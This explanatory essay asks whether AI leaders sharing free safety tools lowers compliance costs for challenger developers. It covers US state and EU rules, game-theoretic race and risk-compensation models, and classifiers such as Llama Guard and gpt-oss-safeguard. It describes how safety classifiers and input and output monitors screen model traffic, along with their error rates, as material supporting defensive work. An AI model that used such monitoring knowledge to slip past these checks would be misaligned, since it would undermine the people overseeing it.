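# Sharing AI safety tools to lower the cost of compliance for new competitors

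## What safety norms cost a challenger and what leaders share

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models give away some of the software they use to make those models safer. They publish models that screen conversations for harmful requests, tests for dangerous abilities, code that puts a hidden mark in generated text or images, and tools for examining the inner workings of a model. Some also pool safety knowledge through industry bodies. One argument for sharing is that it helps safety norms survive competition. A safety norm is a practice that people expect of the most advanced developers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, whether or not a law requires it. Following a norm takes money and time, so a rival that skips the work can release sooner or charge less, which puts pressure on the front-runners to cut back too. Front-runners who want the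 norm to last therefore have a reason to make it cheaper and faster for everyone else to follow.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that many AI companies would prefer less risk than competition pushes them to accept, but that a company that slows down alone may lose ground. In this collective action problem, each company acts in its own interest and all of them end up with more risk than they want. Customers do little to correct it because few of them can judge how safe a complex model is. One remedy they propose is for companies to work together on shared research and engineering problems.

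Their analysis assumes that being early to market brings at least a moderate advantage, which they concede may be false. Latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, partly because they can borrow from the pioneers' research. If AI turns out to be such a market, companies gain less from moving fast, and therefore less from skipping safety work.

Leaders, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are developers at or near the front in AI capability that already follow published safety practices. Challengers, such as Mistral AI in France, develop their own general-purpose models and compete with the leaders from behind or as newcomers. Deployers build products on other companies' models, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model.

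Challengers and deployers are easy to confuse because both can use free safety software, but only challengers can undercut a norm about how to develop frontier models. A million downloads of a shared tool may come almost entirely from deployers, and so would not show that any rival developer has changed its conduct. New York's law makes a similar distinction. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not "frontier developers". A deployer that starts training large models of its own becomes a challenger.

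### The expected practices

By late 2026 a frontier developer faces five main expectations.

- It publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous, how the company looks for them, and what it will do on finding them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, recounts.
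- It tests each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The usual subjects are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and action beyond human control.
- It filters misuse, by screening what users ask and what the model answers, and by training the model to refuse some requests.
- It marks generated content, so that others can later tell that a machine produced it.
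- It reports serious incidents to the authorities, for example a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

Companies adopted some of these practices before any law required them. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. The finding is in the state's statute, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These documents give less support to marking than to the other four practices. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice, mentions watermarks only as one example of how a developer might monitor a model after release.

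### The bill

Compliance cost is everything a developer gives up to follow a norm, and it has three parts. Fixed cost is what the developer pays once, such as the work of designing a test or building a safety classifier (a model that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or harmful). Running cost grows with use. For example, if a classifier reads every conversation, each one adds to the computing bill. The third part is delay and lost features, meaning the weeks spent waiting for a model's test results and the requests the model refuses that a less careful competitor would have served.

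Some costs fall between these two categories because they recur but don't rise with each conversation. A developer has to repeat its capability tests for each new model, and an auditor charges every year. A free tool does not eliminate these costs.

Askell and colleagues describe much the same burdens: spending on data, testing and research into social effects, and the possible loss of first-mover advantage, performance and revenue. In their examples, a speed limit reduces a self-driving car's performance, and a company loses revenue by refusing to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. People who work on AI safety often call such losses of performance, speed or revenue a safety tax.

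Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of tests for biological-weapons risks costs $2 million to design. That is 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 4% for one that takes in $50 million. Running costs are lower for a newcomer, since a company with few users has few conversations to screen. A two-month delay may hurt a challenger with one model and little cash more than a leader with a full range of products, but the challenger may also have fewer customers to lose.

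Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how much compliance really costs. Askell and colleagues give no money figures, and neither the state laws nor the law firms' guides to them give the cost of a framework, a round of testing or an audit. Signatories to the EU code acknowledge that assessing and reducing the gravest risks deserves "significant investment of time and resources", but the code gives no amount.

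A few partial figures exist. According to Rijo, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. If those are hours of individual labour, they equal about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and red-teaming was only part of the model's testing. Large developers in New York must also share the expenses of the state's new oversight office, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets no amount.

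Only the penalties have firm numbers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and failing to register costs $1,000 a day. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. That would not by itself persuade the company to comply if compliance were expensive, although a public finding against it might do more damage than the fine.

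### Who has a legal duty

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a new AI laboratory inside a big technology group can be "large" before it has sold anything.

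The duties that apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, are fairly light. A developer must publish a short report with each new model that covers facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states.

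The expensive duties apply to large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois also require them to register.

Illinois goes further than the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. In its guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers often lack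 audit experience or the necessary independence.

At the end of 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in operation. SB 53 has applied there since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on November 10, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois begins registration on January 1, 2027, but does not require the framework or the audit until 2028.

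Small companies in these states get relief mostly from the thresholds. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Its attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once training exceeds 10^25 operations, as Rijo explains, and has no revenue test. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can therefore bring heavy duties in Europe and none under the three state laws. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers begin a year later. Developers with models on the market before August 2025 have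 until August 2027 to comply.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can show that they meet their mandatory duties by following it. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

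Small and mid-sized signatories get some help. They may put less detail in their reports, and they can ask the EU's AI Office for support in giving outside evaluators access. Two further provisions could matter to challengers of any size:

- A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weights model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. As the best open-weights models improve, more challengers escape this cost.
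- A developer can skip some publication and outside testing if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. The reference model may belong to another company, but only if the developer has enough information about it. A leader that releases a model's parameters together with full safety documentation could, in principle, spare a challenger some of this work.

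The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that 12 developers had publicly disclosed 33 such models by June 2025.

### Below the threshold

A challenger whose training runs stay under these thresholds has no legal duty to follow the norm, and no regulator will fine it for ignoring it. Customers, investors or journalists may still ask why it has no safety framework. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU code may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

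California's legislature left this gap on purpose, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. The number of training operations is also only a rough measure of capability, so a developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more dangerous model without crossing the threshold. For reasons like this, a California agency must review the definitions every year from January 2027.

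The case for making compliance cheaper is strongest for these challengers. A shared tool lowers a cost that companies under a legal duty must pay anyway, while companies with no such duty may decline to pay it at all. Latham & Watkins advise companies close to a threshold to build their compliance systems well before the law applies, so these companies may want the tools early.

### What leaders can share

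Economists distinguish shared goods by whether the owner can exclude outsiders. Anyone can use a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A safety classifier that a leader posts online under a free licence is an example. People can also share a club good without using it up, but outsiders can be excluded. A warning about a new way round models' safeguards would be a club good if it circulated only among members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It would not lower compliance costs for a challenger outside the forum.

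Some public goods exist because the law requires them, such as the safety frameworks that large developers must post on their websites. Any challenger can read these frameworks and borrow their structure, though developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. The borrowing may later help a challenger that grows past the legal thresholds, because all three state laws would then require it to describe how it takes "industry-consensus best practices" into account, and the leaders largely established those practices.

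Software can save more labour than a document can. Signatories to the EU code recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient. Evaluation suites are one of four kinds of tool that leaders release.

| Shared tool | What it does | Part of the bill it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Labels prompts and outputs as allowed or harmful | Fixed cost of building a filter; running cost too, if the shared model is small and fast |
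| Evaluation suite | Tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | Fixed cost of designing tests; some delay, because the tests are ready when the model is |
| Watermarking code | Puts a detectable mark in generated content | Fixed cost of designing the mark and its detector |
| Interpretability tool | Helps researchers examine a model's internal workings | Fixed cost of research and software |

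Every row includes a fixed cost, which is the hardest part for a small company to bear. None of the four tools covers the cost of hiring an auditor or staffing an office that can report an incident within 72 hours. The tools also don't bring back customers who leave when a model refuses a request.

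## How cheaper safety changes a challenger's choice

Consider a challenger that is deciding whether to follow a safety norm for its next model. If it cares only about money, it complies when the benefit at least covers the costs that remain after it has taken what the leaders give away:

B ≥ (1 − σ)F + R + D

B is the benefit of complying, F the fixed cost, R the running cost, and D the cost of delay and lost features, all counted over the model's commercial life. σ (sigma) is the share of the fixed cost that sharing removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The rule assumes that free tools reduce only the fixed cost, though some may also reduce the running cost or save time.

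The figures below are invented for illustration, in millions of dollars. Before any sharing, the fixed cost is 20.

| Situation | B | (1 − σ)F | R | D | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 | Refuses |
| Sharing removes 80% of fixed cost | 30 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 29 | Complies |
| Same sharing, but delay costs more | 30 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 39 | Refuses |

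Sharing brings this challenger in, but the challenger drops out again if delay becomes more expensive, for instance because a rival is about to launch. Even paying its entire fixed cost would not then keep it in, because running cost and delay alone come to $35 million.

Sharing therefore changes the decision only for challengers whose benefit falls in a middle range. When running cost and delay come to 25, a challenger with a benefit below 25 refuses no matter how much the leaders share, and one with a benefit of 45 or more would have complied without help. Between those values, sharing must still remove enough of the fixed cost, which means at least three quarters of it for a challenger with a benefit of 30.

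### What compliance is worth

The benefit can change too. Its main sources, according to Askell and colleagues, are extra revenue from customers who value safety, an intact reputation, fewer lawsuits and penalties, and a lower chance of an accident that hurts the whole industry. Many founders and employees also care about the effects of their products for reasons other than profit, which adds to B.

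Sharing safety tools can both raise and lower B, the benefit of complying. While safety is expensive, a company that pays for it stands out, and a bank choosing a supplier may pay more for its model. Once every supplier has the same free classifier, the bank has no reason to pay extra, which lowers B. If B falls from 30 to 25, the challenger that complied at a cost of 29 refuses again.

But lower compliance costs also make a safety norm easier to enforce. California's legislature spared smaller developers partly because of the burden of compliance, and that reason weakens as the burden shrinks. A large customer can also require a safety test in its contracts if any supplier can download the test. A challenger that refuses then loses sales or faces a penalty, and avoiding those losses is part of B. In the case with a total cost of 39, a $9 million contract open only to compliant suppliers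 would be enough to make compliance the better choice.

Where somebody is willing to enforce a safety norm, the enforcement effect is probably larger than the effect of losing the premium customers pay for safety. Customers who can't judge safety pay little extra for it, so a company has little premium to lose. Without an enforcer, companies can still ignore the norm, even if following it costs less.

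A norm's effect also depends on whom it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the developer of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it. Weak safety rules that bind only the specialists can backfire, while rules that also bind the developer can avoid this. Enforcing a norm only on deployers because they are easy to reach could therefore have worse results than expected.

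### Races and the cost of delay

D depends largely on what competitors do, since a month's delay matters little if every rival waits too. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of this problem in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it.

Each developer in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. "Enmity" measures how much a developer minds losing. A developer with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

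When all the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety of 0.4. To overtake, the challenger must drop its own safety just below 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose to be any safer, the challenger would lower its own safety enough to win. The leader therefore stops at 0.4 and accepts a 60% risk of disaster.

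Cheaper safety lowers the risk of disaster in this model. With two developers and maximum enmity, Bova and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 83% when the cost of full safety is twice the highest possible capability, and 67% when the two are equal. But if lower compliance costs attract a third developer, the risk rises to 75%. A tool that also improves the challenger's product narrows the lead, which makes the winner less safe. In the example above, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the winner's safety.

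The single prize is the least realistic part of this account, because AI firms sell competing models side by side and keep releasing new ones. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Firms in such a race still have a reason to hurry when a rival is close.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) separates the money that safety costs from the time it takes. In its model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe developers pay for safety and move at normal speed, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and move faster, at s times normal speed, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. When a very large prize is close, safe conduct spreads only if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

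A developer that gains 50% in speed by cutting corners will do so unless the chance of a setback exceeds 78%. But once that chance passes 33%, developers would all be better off if nobody cut corners.

The money cost of safety (F) appears in neither threshold because the prize is so much larger, while the speed advantage appears in both. In such a race, the choice depends far more on the delay safety causes (D) than on F, so a free test suite that saves two months is worth more than one that saves only money. When the prize is far off, ordinary earnings matter more and safe developers usually do better, particularly if unsafe ones are likely to get caught.

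### Risk compensation

Developers in the Armstrong model have a fixed capability and decide only how safe to be. Real developers also decide how powerful an AI model to release, and a good safety tool may lead them to release a more powerful one. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of it, the safety-performance tradeoff model, in a 2022 working paper. The research group Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into a web app with Trager, starts from a puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make most AI systems safe and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The model explains this in four steps:

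1. Each developer faces a trade-off, in which more safety means less performance.
2. The breakthrough improves the trade-off for everyone, so each developer could keep its present performance and be safer.
3. Each developer could instead keep its present level of risk and get more performance. Since performance wins customers from rivals, it takes at least part of the gain that way.
4. Its rivals do the same. Nobody pulls ahead, and the extra performance can use up the whole safety gain.

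Compensation stops at what the group calls the performance boundary, the point at which more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A developer at the boundary can't convert a safety gain into performance, so the whole gain lowers risk. Developers that care little about safety are likely to be there already, because they don't limit performance for the sake of caution. Sharing therefore helps most with the developers that care least, provided they use the tool. With more careful developers, a small improvement may achieve nothing, because total safety rises only when the improvement is large enough to push them to the boundary.

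*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simpler model with one developer. Let C be the capability the developer chooses and S the amount of safety work available to it. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer tries to maximize that chance multiplied by the value of success, C + k, where k is how much more it values life without the technology than a disaster. Its best choice is C = S − k.

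If k is zero, capability rises in proportion to safety work and the chance of avoiding disaster is always 37%. If k is above zero, more safety work makes disaster more likely until capability reaches a ceiling. The table applies the formula with k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, and adds a reckless developer that always raises capability to the ceiling.

| Safety work available | Careful developer's capability | Its risk of disaster | Reckless developer's capability | Its risk of disaster |
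|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 3 | 31% |

The first doubling of safety work increases the risk from the careful developer, because it now builds something it had avoided as too dangerous, but cuts the reckless developer's risk by a third. Aircraft may have followed the same pattern as the careful developer. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer.

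Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk highly unlikely in practice. In the model by Trager and colleagues, a net rise occurs only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the competition. The one-developer formula has a similar feature, since doubling safety work halves the exponent at every level of capability. Most shared tools probably don't improve safety at every level. For example, a classifier that catches today's misuse makes today's models safer, but gives a developer little reassurance about a far more capable model.

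In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper about rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that safety improvements can raise total risk until the technology reaches a certain level of safety, after which they always reduce it. That level is lower for bitter rivals, because they need less persuading to use the most dangerous version of the technology.

The effect of AI safety work therefore depends heavily on whether developers are holding back at all. A commenter on the essay doubted that they were, in which case safety work would simply reduce risk. The author agreed that restraint was slight at the time but expected it to grow as systems became more dangerous. Compensation may already have occurred with training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

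By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slowing capability development so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had voiced support. If leading companies do hold back out of caution, they have room to respond to a safety tool by raising performance, which would offset some of the tool's effect. A challenger short of chips and staff is more likely to be at its performance boundary, meaning it already builds the most capable models it can, so the tool should lose less of its effect there. But if the tool also helps the challenger build better models, that boundary can rise.

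Compensation also takes time, so the tool reduces risk with no offset until developers have built the more capable model that it makes acceptable.

### Which competitor to help

Anyone with limited help to give has to choose which developers receive it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study discounts on computing power, which each developer divides between performance and safety. Using computing power for safety lowers the chance of disaster, but safety may become harder to achieve as performance rises. They measure the safety tax by how steeply that difficulty increases with performance.

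When the developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces risk only if θ < α/β, where α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing spent on each, and θ describes how quickly safety falls as performance rises. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing, the limit for θ is 1. When θ is above that limit, a computing discount for everyone makes disaster more likely.

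When one developer is more productive than another, who should get a discount depends on the size of the safety tax. If the tax is heavy, which Jensen and colleagues think is more likely, a discount usually does more good when it goes to the more productive developer, because it relieves the pressure on the front-runner. A discount for the laggard brings the two closer together, and both cut corners on safety. If the tax is light, the discount usually does more good when it goes to the laggard. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because nobody else can then compete.

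Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire. If that developer is only somewhat more worried than its rival, the subsidy may push the rival to take more risk to keep up. The subsidy helps more reliably when the rival sees almost no danger.

These results seem to count against helping challengers with computing power, which a developer can spend on performance as easily as on safety. A set of biological-weapons tests is harder to divert, although the money it saves can still go to either. Jensen and colleagues also leave out firms entering and leaving the market, and new entrants are among the firms that sharing is supposed to reach. Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that help with conditions attached, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, is probably much better than a plain change in price.

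### A bargain or a gift

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out what such a condition might look like. They take the idea from the treaty under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that forgo nuclear weapons. In their model, two states research AI, and ordinary discoveries bring each side modest benefits. At some unknown point, a further discovery produces a transformative AI that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both sides.

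Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the laggard keeps improving but never catches up. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends permanently and both sides race. The threat of that race enforces the deal without any outside authority.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far the laggard is behind. In one example that Stafford and Trager calculate, both sides keep to it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. The gap must fall in a middle range like this when the final prize is very valuable and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, any large enough gap prevents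 a race, sometimes because the laggard gives up, but if they are worth too much, no gap prevents it.

Sharing technology with a laggard can keep it out of the race even when paying it to stay out would fail. A paid laggard falls further behind every year until it is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats. The sharing deal can hold even when the laggard can do research in secret, for instance if accidents are likely or harmful enough that secret research isn't worth the risk.

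A leader that releases code unconditionally under a free licence can't take it back, so a challenger can use it and go on racing. In the decision rule, free release lowers F, while a bargain raises B by giving the challenger something to lose. If the total cost is $39 million and the benefit is $30 million, a bargain offering continued access to technology worth $9 million would raise the benefit enough to match the cost.

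Safety tools give the leader little bargaining power. A challenger that intends to skip safety work has no use for a safety classifier, so threatening to withhold one won't change its plans. The leader has to offer something the challenger wants anyway, such as cheap computing or knowledge that improves its AI systems. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader does share technology of general use. Any such offer may also make the challenger a stronger competitor.

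Their bargain fits AI companies poorly in other respects. It involves only two parties, while the industry has many, and a company whose business is general-purpose models can hardly agree to stop researching them. It is easier to imagine a milder exchange, in which the challenger keeps building models but agrees to run certain tests before release. Giving the safety tools away requires no negotiation or monitoring, and it reaches companies that would never sign an agreement.

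### When safety work speeds up

In most of the models so far, safety improves once and competitors respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models safety as improving continuously. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g below the maximum. The threshold can reasonably represent shared safety work because it protects both firms and neither controls it or pays for it. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

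The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", moving up together at the speed of the threshold. In this model, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for that rate. When the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

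With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths of the maximum. At a disaster rate of 0.3, that acceleration would move the firms from a situation that supports only racing to one that supports only pacing, because a firm that paces would then grow almost as fast as one that races.

That is encouraging for shared safety research, but if danger instead builds up gradually as firms move past the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety progress is very close to the maximum speed. The model also contains a form of risk compensation, because a lower disaster rate at any given distance above the threshold favours racing. Methods that let developers understand and control stronger models arguably raise the threshold, whereas a filter that limits the damage from a poorly understood model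 lowers the disaster rate, so it could encourage firms to hurry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares helping AI companies with safety to limiting their speed. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each company raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to about 54%. A shared limit on the computing used for capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

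These percentages rest on one forecasting group's judgments, so comparing them is more useful than relying on their exact values. More safety work reduces the danger but leaves each company with the same reason to hurry. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties.

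Gan also considers a much more radical kind of sharing, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would slow to the coordinated pace. Sharing safety tools does not have this effect, because a company can give away its classifier and keep its lead.

### What favours cooperation

Askell and colleagues treat the problem as a choice between cooperating, which means developing responsibly, and defecting. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

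- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: the companies gain more when they all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by defecting while the others cooperate.
- Shared downside: the companies suffer more when they all defect.

A company cooperates when it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. Suppose, again for illustration, that it gets 10 if both it and its rival cooperate and 1 if it cooperates alone. If it defects, it gets 9 when its rival cooperates and 4 when its rival also defects. The company will then cooperate only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. If a free tool lowers the cost of cooperating by 2, the payoffs from cooperating rise to 12 and 3, and the company only has to be more than 25% sure.

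The strongest case for sharing in these models is that a company with a free safety tool loses less if it trusts a rival that doesn't cooperate, so companies can cooperate while they are still wary of each other. A company that knows its rival faces lower costs also has more reason to expect cooperation in return, which may make it more willing to cooperate itself. Cooperation is also easier than the one-off game implies when companies meet repeatedly, since they can build trust and retaliate against a company that breaks it.

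Free safety tools help less when two companies are close, because the first to cut corners could still take customers from the other. OpenAI addressed this problem directly in 2018 by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Such a promise is hard to keep in a market where several companies are close at the same time.

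Trust also requires companies to know what their rivals are doing, and shared tests might help with this if developers publish their results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In their model of states racing for a military technology, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

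The AI market looks less decisive than that, since companies that are somewhat behind still find customers. Publishing test results should therefore help on balance. Consistent with this, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that when disaster is only moderately likely, restraint is harder to sustain the longer companies can hide a new model before deploying it, because a company that abandons restraint can build a lead before anyone notices. However, conduct is harder to observe than capability. A company can see that a rival has downloaded a free classifier, but not whether the rival has switched it on.

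## Shared safety classifiers

A safety classifier can label the user's request before the main model runs and label the answer afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes both checks in ChatGPT's image generator. A monitor examines all the text and images that go into the generator and blocks the request if any of them break the rules. It then examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it. The second check is there because a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful result.

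To build a traditional classifier, people collect thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier learns whatever separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, without seeing the policy itself, and sorts new text accordingly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such classifiers can be accurate, fast and cheap to run. But collecting the examples takes time and money, and the classifier needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

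A newer kind of classifier takes the written policy as an input each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and OpenAI suggests that a video-game forum could use it to find posts about cheating. If the forum's policy forbids requests for cheating software but allows complaints about cheats, a player who asks where to find a program that shows opponents through walls would be breaking the policy.

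1. The forum's software sends the model the policy and the post together.
2. The model writes out its reasoning: the post asks for software that gives an unfair advantage, and it isn't a complaint.
3. The model gives its conclusion, that the post breaks the policy.
4. The forum's own software acts on that label. It might delete the post, send it to a moderator or do nothing.

If the moderators later decide to allow cheats in single-player games, they add a sentence to the policy, and the change applies from the next post onwards.

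### Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for both requests and answers, in December 2023. It was part of Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools that also included CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests. Meta wrote in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) that it aimed to "level the playing field" for developers, which is close to the argument for lowering compliance costs. Meta recommended, but did not require, that developers filter all inputs to and outputs from a language model. The licence allowed commercial use. Meta trained the classifier on public datasets and published its method.

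The successors can do more, but their licences are more complicated. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, handles images as well as text. It has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Meta distributes it under its own Llama 4 Community License.

Licence terms can exclude the companies that sharing is meant to reach. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, a catalogue page for an earlier version, states that the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 multimodal models grants no rights to companies based in the European Union. They may only use products that others have built with those models. Mistral AI, a French company, therefore could not build that version of the filter into its own service.

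NVIDIA, which also offers Llama Guard 4, reproduces Meta's in-house test results. In English, the classifier caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In other languages, it caught only 43% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. The English figures are slightly better than those for Llama Guard 3.

When harmful answers are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags 11% of harmless answers produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is harmful and the classifier does as well as it did in the English test. Out of a million answers, it would catch 690 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 110,000 harmless ones. The error rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, because test sets often contain many borderline cases. Still, a challenger that used the filter without adjusting it might annoy a lot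 of customers. It would need staff to adjust the filter to its own traffic or add a second check.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and its policies

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named after their approximate parameter counts in billions. Anyone can use, modify and deploy the models without charge under the Apache 2.0 licence, subject to a short usage policy. They classify only text. OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, an organisation that produces free, open-source safety software.

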